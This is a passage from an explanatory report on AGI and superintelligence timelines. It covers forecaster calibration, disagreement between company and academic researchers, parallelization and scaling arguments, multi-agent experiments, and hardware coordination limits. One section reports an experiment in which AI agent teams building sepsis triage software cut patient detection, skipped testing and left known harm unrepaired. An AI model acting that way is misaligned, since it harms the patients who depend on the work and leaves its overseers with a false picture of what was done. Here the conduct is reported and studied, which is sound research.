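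As a group, the forecasters judged their own uncertainty well. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across seven questions, about 77% of these ranges contained it, although only 58% did for revenue. So people who follow AI closely can be well calibrated a year ahead.

Sarma and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to AGI. Forecasters who are well calibrated on precise questions about next year can be badly calibrated on vague ones about the distant future. AGI hasn't arrived, so there are no resolved forecasts of it to judge forecasters by. The RAND review also notes that most influential models of AI progress come from single teams or individuals, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce their results.

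The review therefore gives specific predicted dates a low robustness rating, well below that of the general movement toward earlier dates. Robustness here means how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurate it is.

A rough calculation suggests how much the short-range errors might matter. The LEAP experts' median forecast put AGI 24 years away, in 2050. Their forecast for the end of 2026 assumed a doubling every seven months, while the recent trend was one every four, so they underestimated the pace by a factor of 1.75. If the same error applied to the whole path to AGI, the wait would shrink to about 14 years, which would move the date to 2040. If it applied only to the half of the wait that depends on skills like coding and mathematics, the date would be about 2045. Any superintelligence date counted forward from AGI would move by the same amount.

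Nobody knows what the right fraction is, and the experts may not have reasoned from a pace of progress at all. People who already expected AGI soon also have less to correct. In July 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, and moved his dates about one year earlier. He thought full automation of AI research was now imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but could still take until the mid-2030s. He saw AI's continuing weakness at messy, real-world tasks as a reason for a later date.

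Wiblin also said that the big surge in AI mathematics he had once expected hadn't happened so far. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution two months later.

### Company researchers and academics

Forecasts also depend on who counts as an expert. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI that could do AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had worked at one before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

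Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to such AI through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with groundbreaking research ideas, partly because even human experts struggle to recognize such ideas in advance. The two groups disagreed less about whether AI could improve itself at all. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

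One explanation for the split is that company researchers know more. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one skeptical argument after another turn out to be false. If this firsthand experience explains the split, outsiders should move their forecasts toward the insiders' dates.

Selection would produce the same split even if both groups knew the same things. Interviewees at the companies said that "deep believers" in the technology often leave universities to work there. A company's staff would then be optimistic because optimists were more likely to apply, and their agreement with one another would be weak evidence for an early date.

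Financial incentives could also lead companies to forecast earlier dates. Some of the more skeptical interviewees said that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors rather than to academic reviewers. Sarma and colleagues argue that investment isn't independent evidence for these forecasts, because the companies that spend the most on AI also make some of the boldest predictions. A company may also spend heavily because it fears falling behind a rival, whatever it believes about when superintelligence will arrive.

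Company employees may have a motive to predict that AGI will arrive early, but academics face pressure to predict later dates. One interviewee said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being thought "a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described skepticism as part of academic culture. Academics have good reason to be cautious, given AI's long history of broken promises, but a researcher who would lose standing by predicting AGI soon also has a motive to give a later date.

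The four former company researchers might have helped to separate these explanations, since they had seen the work from inside and were no longer paid for it. But their views were mixed, and four people are too few to settle the question. The full sample has its own biases. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed. They found some through personal contacts and others by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", so the sample probably has a larger share of people who take the idea seriously than the field as a whole.

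Even people who think AGI could come soon don't always believe AI companies' official forecasts. Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined that forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

Forecasters with no stake in AI may know too little about the technology, so choosing them doesn't solve the problem. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give technical knowledge and forecasting skill in predictions about AGI. They also cite Armstrong and Sotala, who analyzed 95 dated predictions and found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

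## The argument that machine intelligence avoids human coordination limits

Forecasters who read benchmark scores correctly could still predict too late a date for superintelligence if they assume that machine intelligence grows the way human intelligence does. People can't enlarge their brains, so they take on harder problems by forming larger groups, which spend much of their effort keeping members informed. AI developers can instead enlarge a single model or run thousands of copies of it.

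The argument that this will bring superintelligence early has no single author, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. A human brain cannot grow to meet a harder problem. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes the physical limits.
2. People therefore work in groups, which lose output to communication and training. The software engineer Fred Brooks described these losses in the 1970s, and Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”*, argued that the growth of knowledge forces people to rely more on teams.
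3. Developers can train one neural network on far more material than any person could study. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, concludes that digital computation is probably much better than brains at acquiring knowledge.
4. Copies of a network can share what they learn without putting it into words. Hinton makes this claim too, and Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, applies it to whole companies.
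5. Machine intelligence can therefore keep growing where human groups stall, and superintelligence should arrive earlier than the pace of human research suggests.

The first four statements are largely true, but the conclusion does not follow from them without numbers, because enlarging a network and adding copies of it also bring diminishing returns.

### Why groups of people lose output

Sotala points out that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, that brains use a lot of energy, and that wiring takes up a growing share of a brain as the number of neurons rises. None of these limits depends on how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if they had stopped human intelligence at exactly the point where more of it no longer helps.

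Intelligence depends on more than size. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and Sotala cites AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that evolution would have got from chimpanzees to people much faster if a larger brain had been enough. The way the brain works must have improved too. A bigger neural network may likewise achieve little without better methods, although a fairly small improvement in method could make a large difference.

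A group can hold more knowledge than one brain, but its members have to communicate. If everyone in a group of n people needs to talk to everyone else, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. Suppose each person spends 1% of the working week on each colleague. In a group of 10, everyone has 91% of the week left, so the group does the work of 9.1 people. A group of 50 does the work of 25.5 people. In a group of 100, everyone has only 1% of the week left, and the whole group produces as much as one person working alone.

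Organizations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. In a company of 100 where everyone but the head has one manager, there are only 99 reporting lines. But information then reaches the top in summaries. Patel notes that the head of Google sees filtered reports and can't follow every decision that hundreds of teams make.

Brooks's law says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and the people who train them have less time for their own work. Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", since some work divides easily. But extra people can't speed up work whose steps must follow one another. His example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are involved.

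New inventors have to learn what earlier ones discovered, and the amount to learn keeps growing. They can study for longer or specialize more narrowly, and narrow specialists need colleagues. Jones, an economist, found signs of both responses in 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33 over the period, and it increased in all 36 technological categories. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about eight months per decade, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields. Jones cites the microprocessor as an invention that needed a team. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin, to turn it into a working chip.

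Jones calls this the burden of knowledge, and thinks it could explain why productivity growth did not accelerate during the 20th century even though far more people were doing research. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this, suggesting for example that research institutions might be wasting the extra resources, or that new ideas might face more barriers to becoming products. The cause matters for AI because copying a trained model removes the burden of learning. Copying would help much less if inventors had already made most of the easy discoveries.

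### What a neural network can do instead

A neural network trained on both medicine and statistics may pick up a pattern that a doctor and a statistician would find only by talking to each other. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton was delighted by an example from May 2026, in which an AI settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it.

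Discoveries of this kind require more than wide knowledge. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, the best language models of early 2023 had more general knowledge than any living person but did little better than guessing on science questions that required reasoning. Reasoning models overtook experts with doctorates on those questions about 18 months later.

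Hinton argues that copies of a neural network can pool what they learn from different data. Two copies start with identical weights, and each calculates how its weights should change to fit the data it processes. Both then apply the average of those changes. If one copy would raise a certain weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and the other would lower it to 0.48, the average change is +0.01, so both move to 0.51. After many rounds, each copy has learned from data that only the other has processed. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so a change that stores a fact in one brain wouldn't store it in another.

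Hinton says in a podcast interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits of information. If a spoken sentence carries 100 bits and takes five seconds, a person would have to talk nonstop for about 1,600 years to convey as much. He said in a 2025 lecture, summarized in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, that digital networks are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

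These figures exaggerate the practical advantage. Most of the trillion bits are tiny adjustments, while one well-chosen sentence can save a colleague a month of work. Averaging also works only while the copies remain nearly identical. Companies use it mainly in training, and the models they deploy generally have fixed weights. AI agents working together on a problem mostly exchange text, as people do, though they read and write it much faster.

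Computer chips also have to coordinate during training. They wait for one another's updates, and communication tends to take up more of their time as their number grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists hardware delays among the factors that could eventually limit the size of training runs. But engineers can measure and reduce delays between chips more easily than misunderstandings between people.

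Copying is useful even if the copies never learn from one another. Years of training produce one human engineer, but a company can run as many copies of a trained AI model as its chips allow. Patel imagines a company that copies its best engineers, including the skills they can't explain, and replaces its middle managers with copies of its chief executive. In his scenario, specialized copies report to a central model, which absorbs everything they have learned. He assumes that AI can already do almost anything a person can, and he is only "25% sure" that companies would work roughly like this.

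Sotala adds that an AI could follow several lines of thought at once. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they can usually handle about three causes and six steps. A researcher who studies one part of a question in depth may also lose track of the rest. An AI could run a separate process for each part and another to combine the results.

### The parallelization penalty

Even with perfect communication, 10,000 researchers would not make discoveries 10,000 times as fast as one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. Two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but two research teams may write the same paper, and the second copy adds almost nothing. Much research also can't be done in parallel, because each experiment depends on the result of the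 one before it.

A common way to model this shortfall, the parallelization penalty, is a power law:

research output = N^λ

Here N is the number of researchers, and λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, output grows in proportion to N. If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of N, so 10,000 times as many researchers produce only 100 times as much research.

Faster thinking avoids this penalty. If researchers think 100 times as fast, each step in a chain of reasoning takes a hundredth of the time, and nobody has to repeat anyone else's work. Getting the same 100-fold increase by adding researchers would take 10,000 times as many. An AI company that could choose between speed and numbers would therefore choose speed, as far as its chips allowed. But the full benefit applies only to research that consists of thinking, because an experiment takes as long however fast the researcher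 thinks.

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered what would happen if each employee were replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would provide 900 times as much mental labor, but if λ is 0.5, it would be worth only about 164 times as much (30 × √30). The researchers thought a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back further.

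The values of λ in these discussions are mostly educated guesses. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland in effect assume 0.7 when an AI company grows from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Output roughly triples in each case, although the first increase in staff is fivefold and the second is fiftyfold. A reply in the comments considers a value of 0.4, at which 50 times as many workers increase speed only about fivefold. At that value, 1,000 researchers would produce as much as one of them thinking 16 times as fast, which seems low for a laboratory of that size.

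Values of λ for people may not apply to AI, because they combine losses from poor coordination with losses from repeated work. Copies of one model might understand one another well and need no separate training, which would reduce coordination losses. But they might repeat one another's work more often than people do, since copies tend to have the same ideas. Another comment on *Slow corporations* suggests that 1,000 AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times. Better coordination would therefore remove only part of the penalty, and nobody knows how large that part is.

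### Scaling laws

A single larger network avoids the problem of repeated work, but it has diminishing returns of its own. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a text and measure how wrong its predictions are. The error falls as they use more computation, along a curve that researchers call a scaling law:

error = E + A / C^α

C is the amount of computation, and researchers estimate A and α from experiments. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nothing can predict every word a person will write. The rest of the error is the reducible error.

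Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/α) times as much computation. Early studies of language models, around 2020, put α near 0.05, which makes the factor 2²⁰, or about a million. Those early exponents are now history. Later work that estimated E separately implied exponents nearer 0.15, and the difference is enormous:

| Exponent α | Computation needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 1,000,000 times as much |
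| 0.10 | About 1,000 times as much |
| 0.15 | About 100 times as much |
| 0.20 | 32 times as much |

Neither exponent is a good guide to the models of late 2026, which owe much of their ability to training in reasoning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* noted in 2025 that simply enlarging the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, seemed to bring smaller gains. Training in reasoning already accounted for a growing share of progress.

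A small fall in prediction error can also bring a large gain in ability. According to the same paper, training GPT-4 took between 100,000 and a million times as much effective computation as training GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about four years earlier. (Effective computation counts better algorithms as extra computing power.) With an exponent of 0.05, even a millionfold increase would only have halved the reducible error. Yet GPT-2 wrote grammatical but nearly meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about law and science.

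AI improved this quickly because companies were increasing effective computation more than tenfold a year when the paper appeared. Human research effort was growing about 4% a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes about 350 years. If effective computation had grown that slowly, the reducible error would have fallen by only about 0.2% a year, given an exponent of 0.05.

Machine intelligence therefore scales differently from human groups, but not necessarily faster. Comparing a λ of 0.5 with an α of 0.05 is meaningless because λ concerns research output and α concerns prediction error. The pace of progress depends on how fast computation grows and how much ability each increase adds. The growth in computation may not last. The Forethought paper estimated that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they reached limits such as electricity supply, probably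 well within a decade. Without better algorithms, a 10,000-fold increase would reduce the reducible error by 37% if α is 0.05 and by 75% if it is 0.15.

### Diversity and accumulated culture

The argument focuses mainly on the drawbacks of groups, but people also benefit from working with others who think differently. Sotala reports that in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, forecasters in teams had Brier scores 0.05 to 0.10 better, on a scale from 0 to 2, than people with similar training who worked alone. Team members can pursue different leads and notice one another's mistakes, while identical copies of an AI may all make the same mistake.

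The formula that converts correlated benchmarks into an equivalent number of independent ones also works for opinions. As a hypothetical example, suppose the errors of 100 people have a correlation of 0.3, while those of 1,000 AI copies have a correlation of 0.9. The people's average opinion is then equivalent to about 3.3 independent opinions, and the copies' average to only about 1.1. A much larger group can therefore be less useful if its members' errors are more correlated.

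Developers can make copies differ by giving them different data, instructions or specialties, and Patel expects companies to use highly specialized copies. But the more the copies' weights differ, the less well averaging them works, and the more likely the copies are to misunderstand one another. Developers would therefore give up some advantages of identical copies to gain those of diversity. Shared errors matter less in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof.

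A deeper objection is that comparing one brain with one network underrates human intelligence, because most of what people can do depends on what they learned from others. Patel quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as "collective brains" that innovate faster when ideas spread easily between people and generations. Writing, schools and libraries have extended human thought for thousands of years without brains getting bigger. To speed up science greatly, AI would have to outperform this whole system, not just the best individuals in it.

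Patel accepts Henrich's account but thinks it favors AI. People can't copy knowledge from one brain to another, so each generation spends years learning what the previous one knew, while a copy of a model starts with everything the original knew. Patel also cites historical evidence that larger populations produce new ideas faster, and the population of AI workers could become far larger than any company's staff. AI models already absorb much of human culture from their training text. However, they can't learn unwritten skills from that text, and they need another source for knowledge that people don't yet have.

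Lichtenberg reports Hinton's view that models can generate some of this knowledge themselves. If a model reasons its way to a conclusion that contradicts its other beliefs, it can learn by correcting the mistake, without new data. In mathematics, an AI can also propose conjectures and test them. Sotala thinks AI could learn a great deal about other fields, including human behavior, from existing records, but accepts that physics would probably require new experiments. The objection from culture is therefore weak for mathematics and programming, but stronger for subjects that require new physical evidence.

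Some things may be too uncertain for any intelligence to predict well. Sotala quotes Neil Lawrence, a critic of Bostrom's work on superintelligence, who argues that small uncertainties build up until predictions become useless, no matter how much computation is used. Sotala replies that people may still be far from that limit. In the forecasting tournament, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, probably without considering vastly more factors.

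### From the argument to a date

The coordination argument does not show when superintelligence will arrive. To estimate a date, a forecaster also needs to know when AI will do research about as well as people, how fast the amount of AI labor will grow after that, how large the parallelization penalty is, and how much research separates human-level AI from superintelligence.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence will arrive when yearly research output has grown 100-fold. If the amount of research labor multiplies by g each year, the wait in years is

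ln(100) / [λ × ln(g)]

The table uses three growth rates from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*: its estimate of the trend in AI labor in 2025, its conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers, and the growth of human research effort.

| λ | AI labor grows 25-fold a year | AI labor grows 5-fold a year | Human labor grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 years | 4 years | 168 years |
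| 0.5 | 3 years | 6 years | 235 years |
| 0.3 | 5 years | 10 years | 391 years |

Even with a heavy penalty, AI labor growing at these rates would increase research output 100-fold within about ten years. The calculation assumes that experiments and computing power don't hold the research back. It also starts when AI matches human researchers, and the coordination argument can't be used to predict when that will happen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this as likely within two decades, based on benchmark scores and trends in computing power rather than the coordination argument. Sotala found no practical lower limit on how long AI would take to become superhuman and considered days or weeks plausible, but failing to find a lower limit is not evidence that the time will be short.

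Not everyone who believes digital intelligence has advantages expects it to surpass people soon. Hinton said in May 2026 that AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade, but he spoke of the next 20 years when he discussed AI matching Einstein. Twenty years from then is close to 2047, the surveyed researchers' median date for HLMI. Patel developed his essay with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

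The argument therefore applies mainly to the wait between human-level AI and superintelligence, which the surveyed researchers' answers imply is about 24 years. If AI labor multiplies as fast as assumed in the table, that estimate is probably much too long. A forecaster who kept the 2047 date for HLMI might then expect superintelligence in the early 2050s, not around 2071. Superintelligence could arrive before 2047 if AI matched human researchers before it reached HLMI, or if AI greatly sped up AI research while people were still better at much of the work.

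## What experiments show about coordination among AI systems

The argument that machine intelligence avoids human coordination limits applies less well to a team of copies than to a single model. A single model can use everything it has worked out so far, as long as this fits in its context (the text it can take into account at once). Each copy in a team has its own context and learns what the others have found only by reading what they write, so the team can lose information and repeat work, much as a group of people does.

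### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with small teams on six benchmarks. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four kinds of team. In the simplest kind, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the other three, a lead agent directed the work, the agents debated as equals, or they did both. Each team had about the same total computing budget as a single agent, so it could not do better just by computing more.

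| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Computer administration | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a company while a second reads its official filings and a third studies its operations, and a lead agent can combine their findings. Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful. The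 messages between them used up computation that a single agent would have spent on the task.

Averaged over all benchmarks and kinds of team, working in teams lowered performance by 0.3%. Teams tended to do worse where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because they had less to gain and communication still added overhead. That overhead also grew quickly with team size. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns the agents take rises with roughly the 1.72 power of team size, so doubling a large team would more than triple the turns (2^1.72 ≈ 3.3). But they fitted the curve to very small teams, and the largest team in any of their tests had nine agents.

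The study also found that, by the researchers' measure, errors spread about four times as much when nobody checked the agents' work as when a lead agent checked it. The effect on final results was smaller, with unchecked teams failing 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for building applications. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) used per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

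These results may not last. Kim and colleagues used models that are now more than a year old, such as GPT-5, and that may not have been trained for teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many agent teams rely on elaborate written instructions, and predicts that this will change. The experiment also kept computing budgets equal, so it tests only whether dividing a fixed amount of computation among several agents helps. It doesn't measure how much a company would gain by running ten times as many agents on ten times as many chips, although being able to give each copy its own chips is one of the main attractions of copying a model.

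### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Newer models still have trouble working together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent split it among eight coding agents that could not message one another.

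The instructions set two conflicting goals. The software should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the average cost should stay below $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Among 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them. Even with no false alarms, that costs an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

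With a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Missing cases also saved money, so this does not show that the team was bad at programming. But the teams often seem to have made this tradeoff without anyone examining it. Each coder looked after its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data. When teams did notice that the software was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, which they first studied in bystanders who failed to help in an emergency.

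Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the records and note whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to repair it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on average. Adjusting for those three behaviors reduced the gap to about 4 points, so they statistically account for 84% of it. A team that tests its work may also be more careful in other ways, so this does not prove that the behaviors caused the difference. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the same behaviors explained much less.

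More capable models did not reliably avoid the problem. The Mythos preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the recommender. Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager document the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any file. Human organizations use similar measures, but a company can make an AI agent its safety lead by writing a few lines of instructions.

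In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the teams completed jobs worth 30% of the best achievable total, while a single agent acting for everyone reached 64%. With the smaller Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

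In another test, four agents each wanted to get a software fix into a release before a deadline, but the shared test machines could not process every fix in time. The Opus 5 team achieved 81% of the best possible value, and the single agent achieved 92%. Depending on the model and scenario, the teams' order agreed with the order of importance for 19–49% of pairs of fixes, while a random order would agree for about half. Once the agents knew the release manager's priorities and a lead agent dropped the last fix, the teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents who knew the priorities did about as well without a lead, so they had mainly lacked a common set of priorities.

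Agents also often acted without reading their messages. When they arranged group meals and trips, one person's special request had nearly always been sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the message in its context only about half to two-thirds of the time. In reruns of failed Opus 5 cases, a rule that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages raised the share of runs in which the team honored the request from 46% to 73%.

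Paliskara and colleagues probably overstate the coordination difficulties an AI company would face, because the company would give its research agents a common goal. Its projects would still compete for chips, however. Paliskara and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which AI teams in simulated consulting and software firms were more effective than single agents, but less well aligned.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

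OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a team more than a hundred times as large as any in these experiments. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organized the work.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Agents could exchange messages only within their group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that the motion of a fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other prize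 problems and gave them the new result. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution roughly 88 hours after the start. A separate model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify.

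People therefore made several of the decisions that coordinated the agents, including which problem to focus on. OpenAI's system also relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method, but OpenAI denies this.

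The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. A group of 10,000 agents has about 50 million possible pairs, so if each message went to one agent, at most about 5% of the pairs were ever in contact. The team avoided the overhead of all-to-all communication mostly because its agents worked independently.

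OpenAI has not published a comparison with smaller teams using the same model on the same problem, so nobody can calculate how much the extra agents contributed. But a rough calculation shows how a large team can save time even if most of its work is wasted. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, one agent would need about 41 years to write the team's 130 billion tokens. If 99% of that output was useless or repeated, an agent that wrote only the useful 1% would still need about five months, while the team took less than four days.

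This waste was affordable. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

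### What a checkable result changes

Mathematics suits large teams because a single correct proof is enough, and other agents can recognize it. If n agents work independently and each has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each agent independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 1,000 agents and over 99.99% with 10,000. But those 10,000 agents would produce about 10 right answers and 9,990 wrong ones, and if nobody can tell them apart, adding more agents doesn't make a right answer easier to find.

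The formula assumes that the agents fail for different reasons. Copies of one model may all overlook the same needed idea, and if there is a 50% chance that they do, adding copies cannot raise the chance of success above 50%. OpenAI probably reduced this risk by giving groups opposite versions of the problem and different approaches.

Checking also makes it easier to divide a long proof among agents. Once someone has confirmed one agent's intermediate result, other agents can use it without redoing the work behind it. In business strategy or medicine, an agent might have to know how a colleague reached a conclusion before deciding how much to trust it. However, OpenAI describes the Lean check as coming after the search, so during the search the agents presumably relied mostly on reading one another's arguments. This is slower and less certain than a computer check, but still easier in mathematics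 than in most subjects.

A check helps only if some agent carries it out. The sepsis teams could have used patient records with known diagnoses to measure how many cases their software missed, but they often didn't. In mathematics, the goal is a proof that survives checking, so the agents have less room to finish their own parts and ignore the overall result.

### Communication between chips

Putting more computation into one model avoids coordination problems between agents, but the chips that train the model still have to combine the weight changes they each calculate at every update. For the largest models, engineers also split individual calculations between chips, which then have to exchange data many times during each update.

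So far, coordination losses have been small compared with those of human groups. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of training the Apertus models, describes a "communication wall" that became the main bottleneck. After the engineers improved the network and software, efficiency was still about 80% with 4,096 chips. If that figure is relative to their smallest test, on 32 chips, then 128 times as many chips did the work about 102 times as fast. In the power law for the parallelization penalty, that gives a λ of about 0.95, far higher than the 0.3 to 0.7 that people guess for human researchers.

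*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, estimates how large a training run can be if it must finish within three months. In their model, as summarized in Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, efficiency drops beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations because chips spend more of their time moving data. At about 2 × 10³¹ operations, a run becomes impossible with standard methods, no matter how many chips a company buys.

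The second limit comes from delay. In Epoch AI's example, a network has 120 layers, and chips must exchange results four times per layer during each update. If every exchange takes at least 9 millionths of a second, an update takes at least

4 × 120 × 0.000009 ≈ 0.0043 seconds

Three months then allow at most about 1.8 billion updates. Each update must wait for the previous one, so extra chips can't raise this limit. If the model processes 4 million tokens per update and needs 20 tokens of training text per weight, it can have at most about 400 trillion weights.

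The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026 and projects runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028. Training efficiency would begin to fall at about that scale. But if models can process much more text per update, as later research suggests, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency would hold up until about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. Training computation has been growing about fivefold a year, and if that continued from the 2026 estimate, it would reach 3 × 10³⁰ around 2031.

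Distance between data centers might slow training only slightly. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations at 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. A signal would take 0.024 seconds to travel that length, while each update would take nearly five seconds. Spreading out the run would add at most 5% to the training time and less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. The plan assumes that each update uses a very large batch of text and that the chips within each site can coordinate.

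Engineers can also let parts of a training run work separately for longer. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods would have allowed over such links. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with the conventional one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports comparable results for several sizes and types of model, though the method may lose more accuracy at the largest scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* notes that the largest models trained over the ordinary internet used about a thousandth of the computation of leading ones.

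These limits apply mainly when a model is learning to predict text. In reasoning training, a model makes many separate attempts at problems, and chips can run those attempts with much less communication.

### Where the coordination argument holds

The hardware evidence supports the claim that one network can learn from far more material than any person can, with only modest losses from spreading the work over thousands of chips. It also supports Hinton's claim that copies of a network can pool what they learn, at least during training, even when they are in data centers far from each other.

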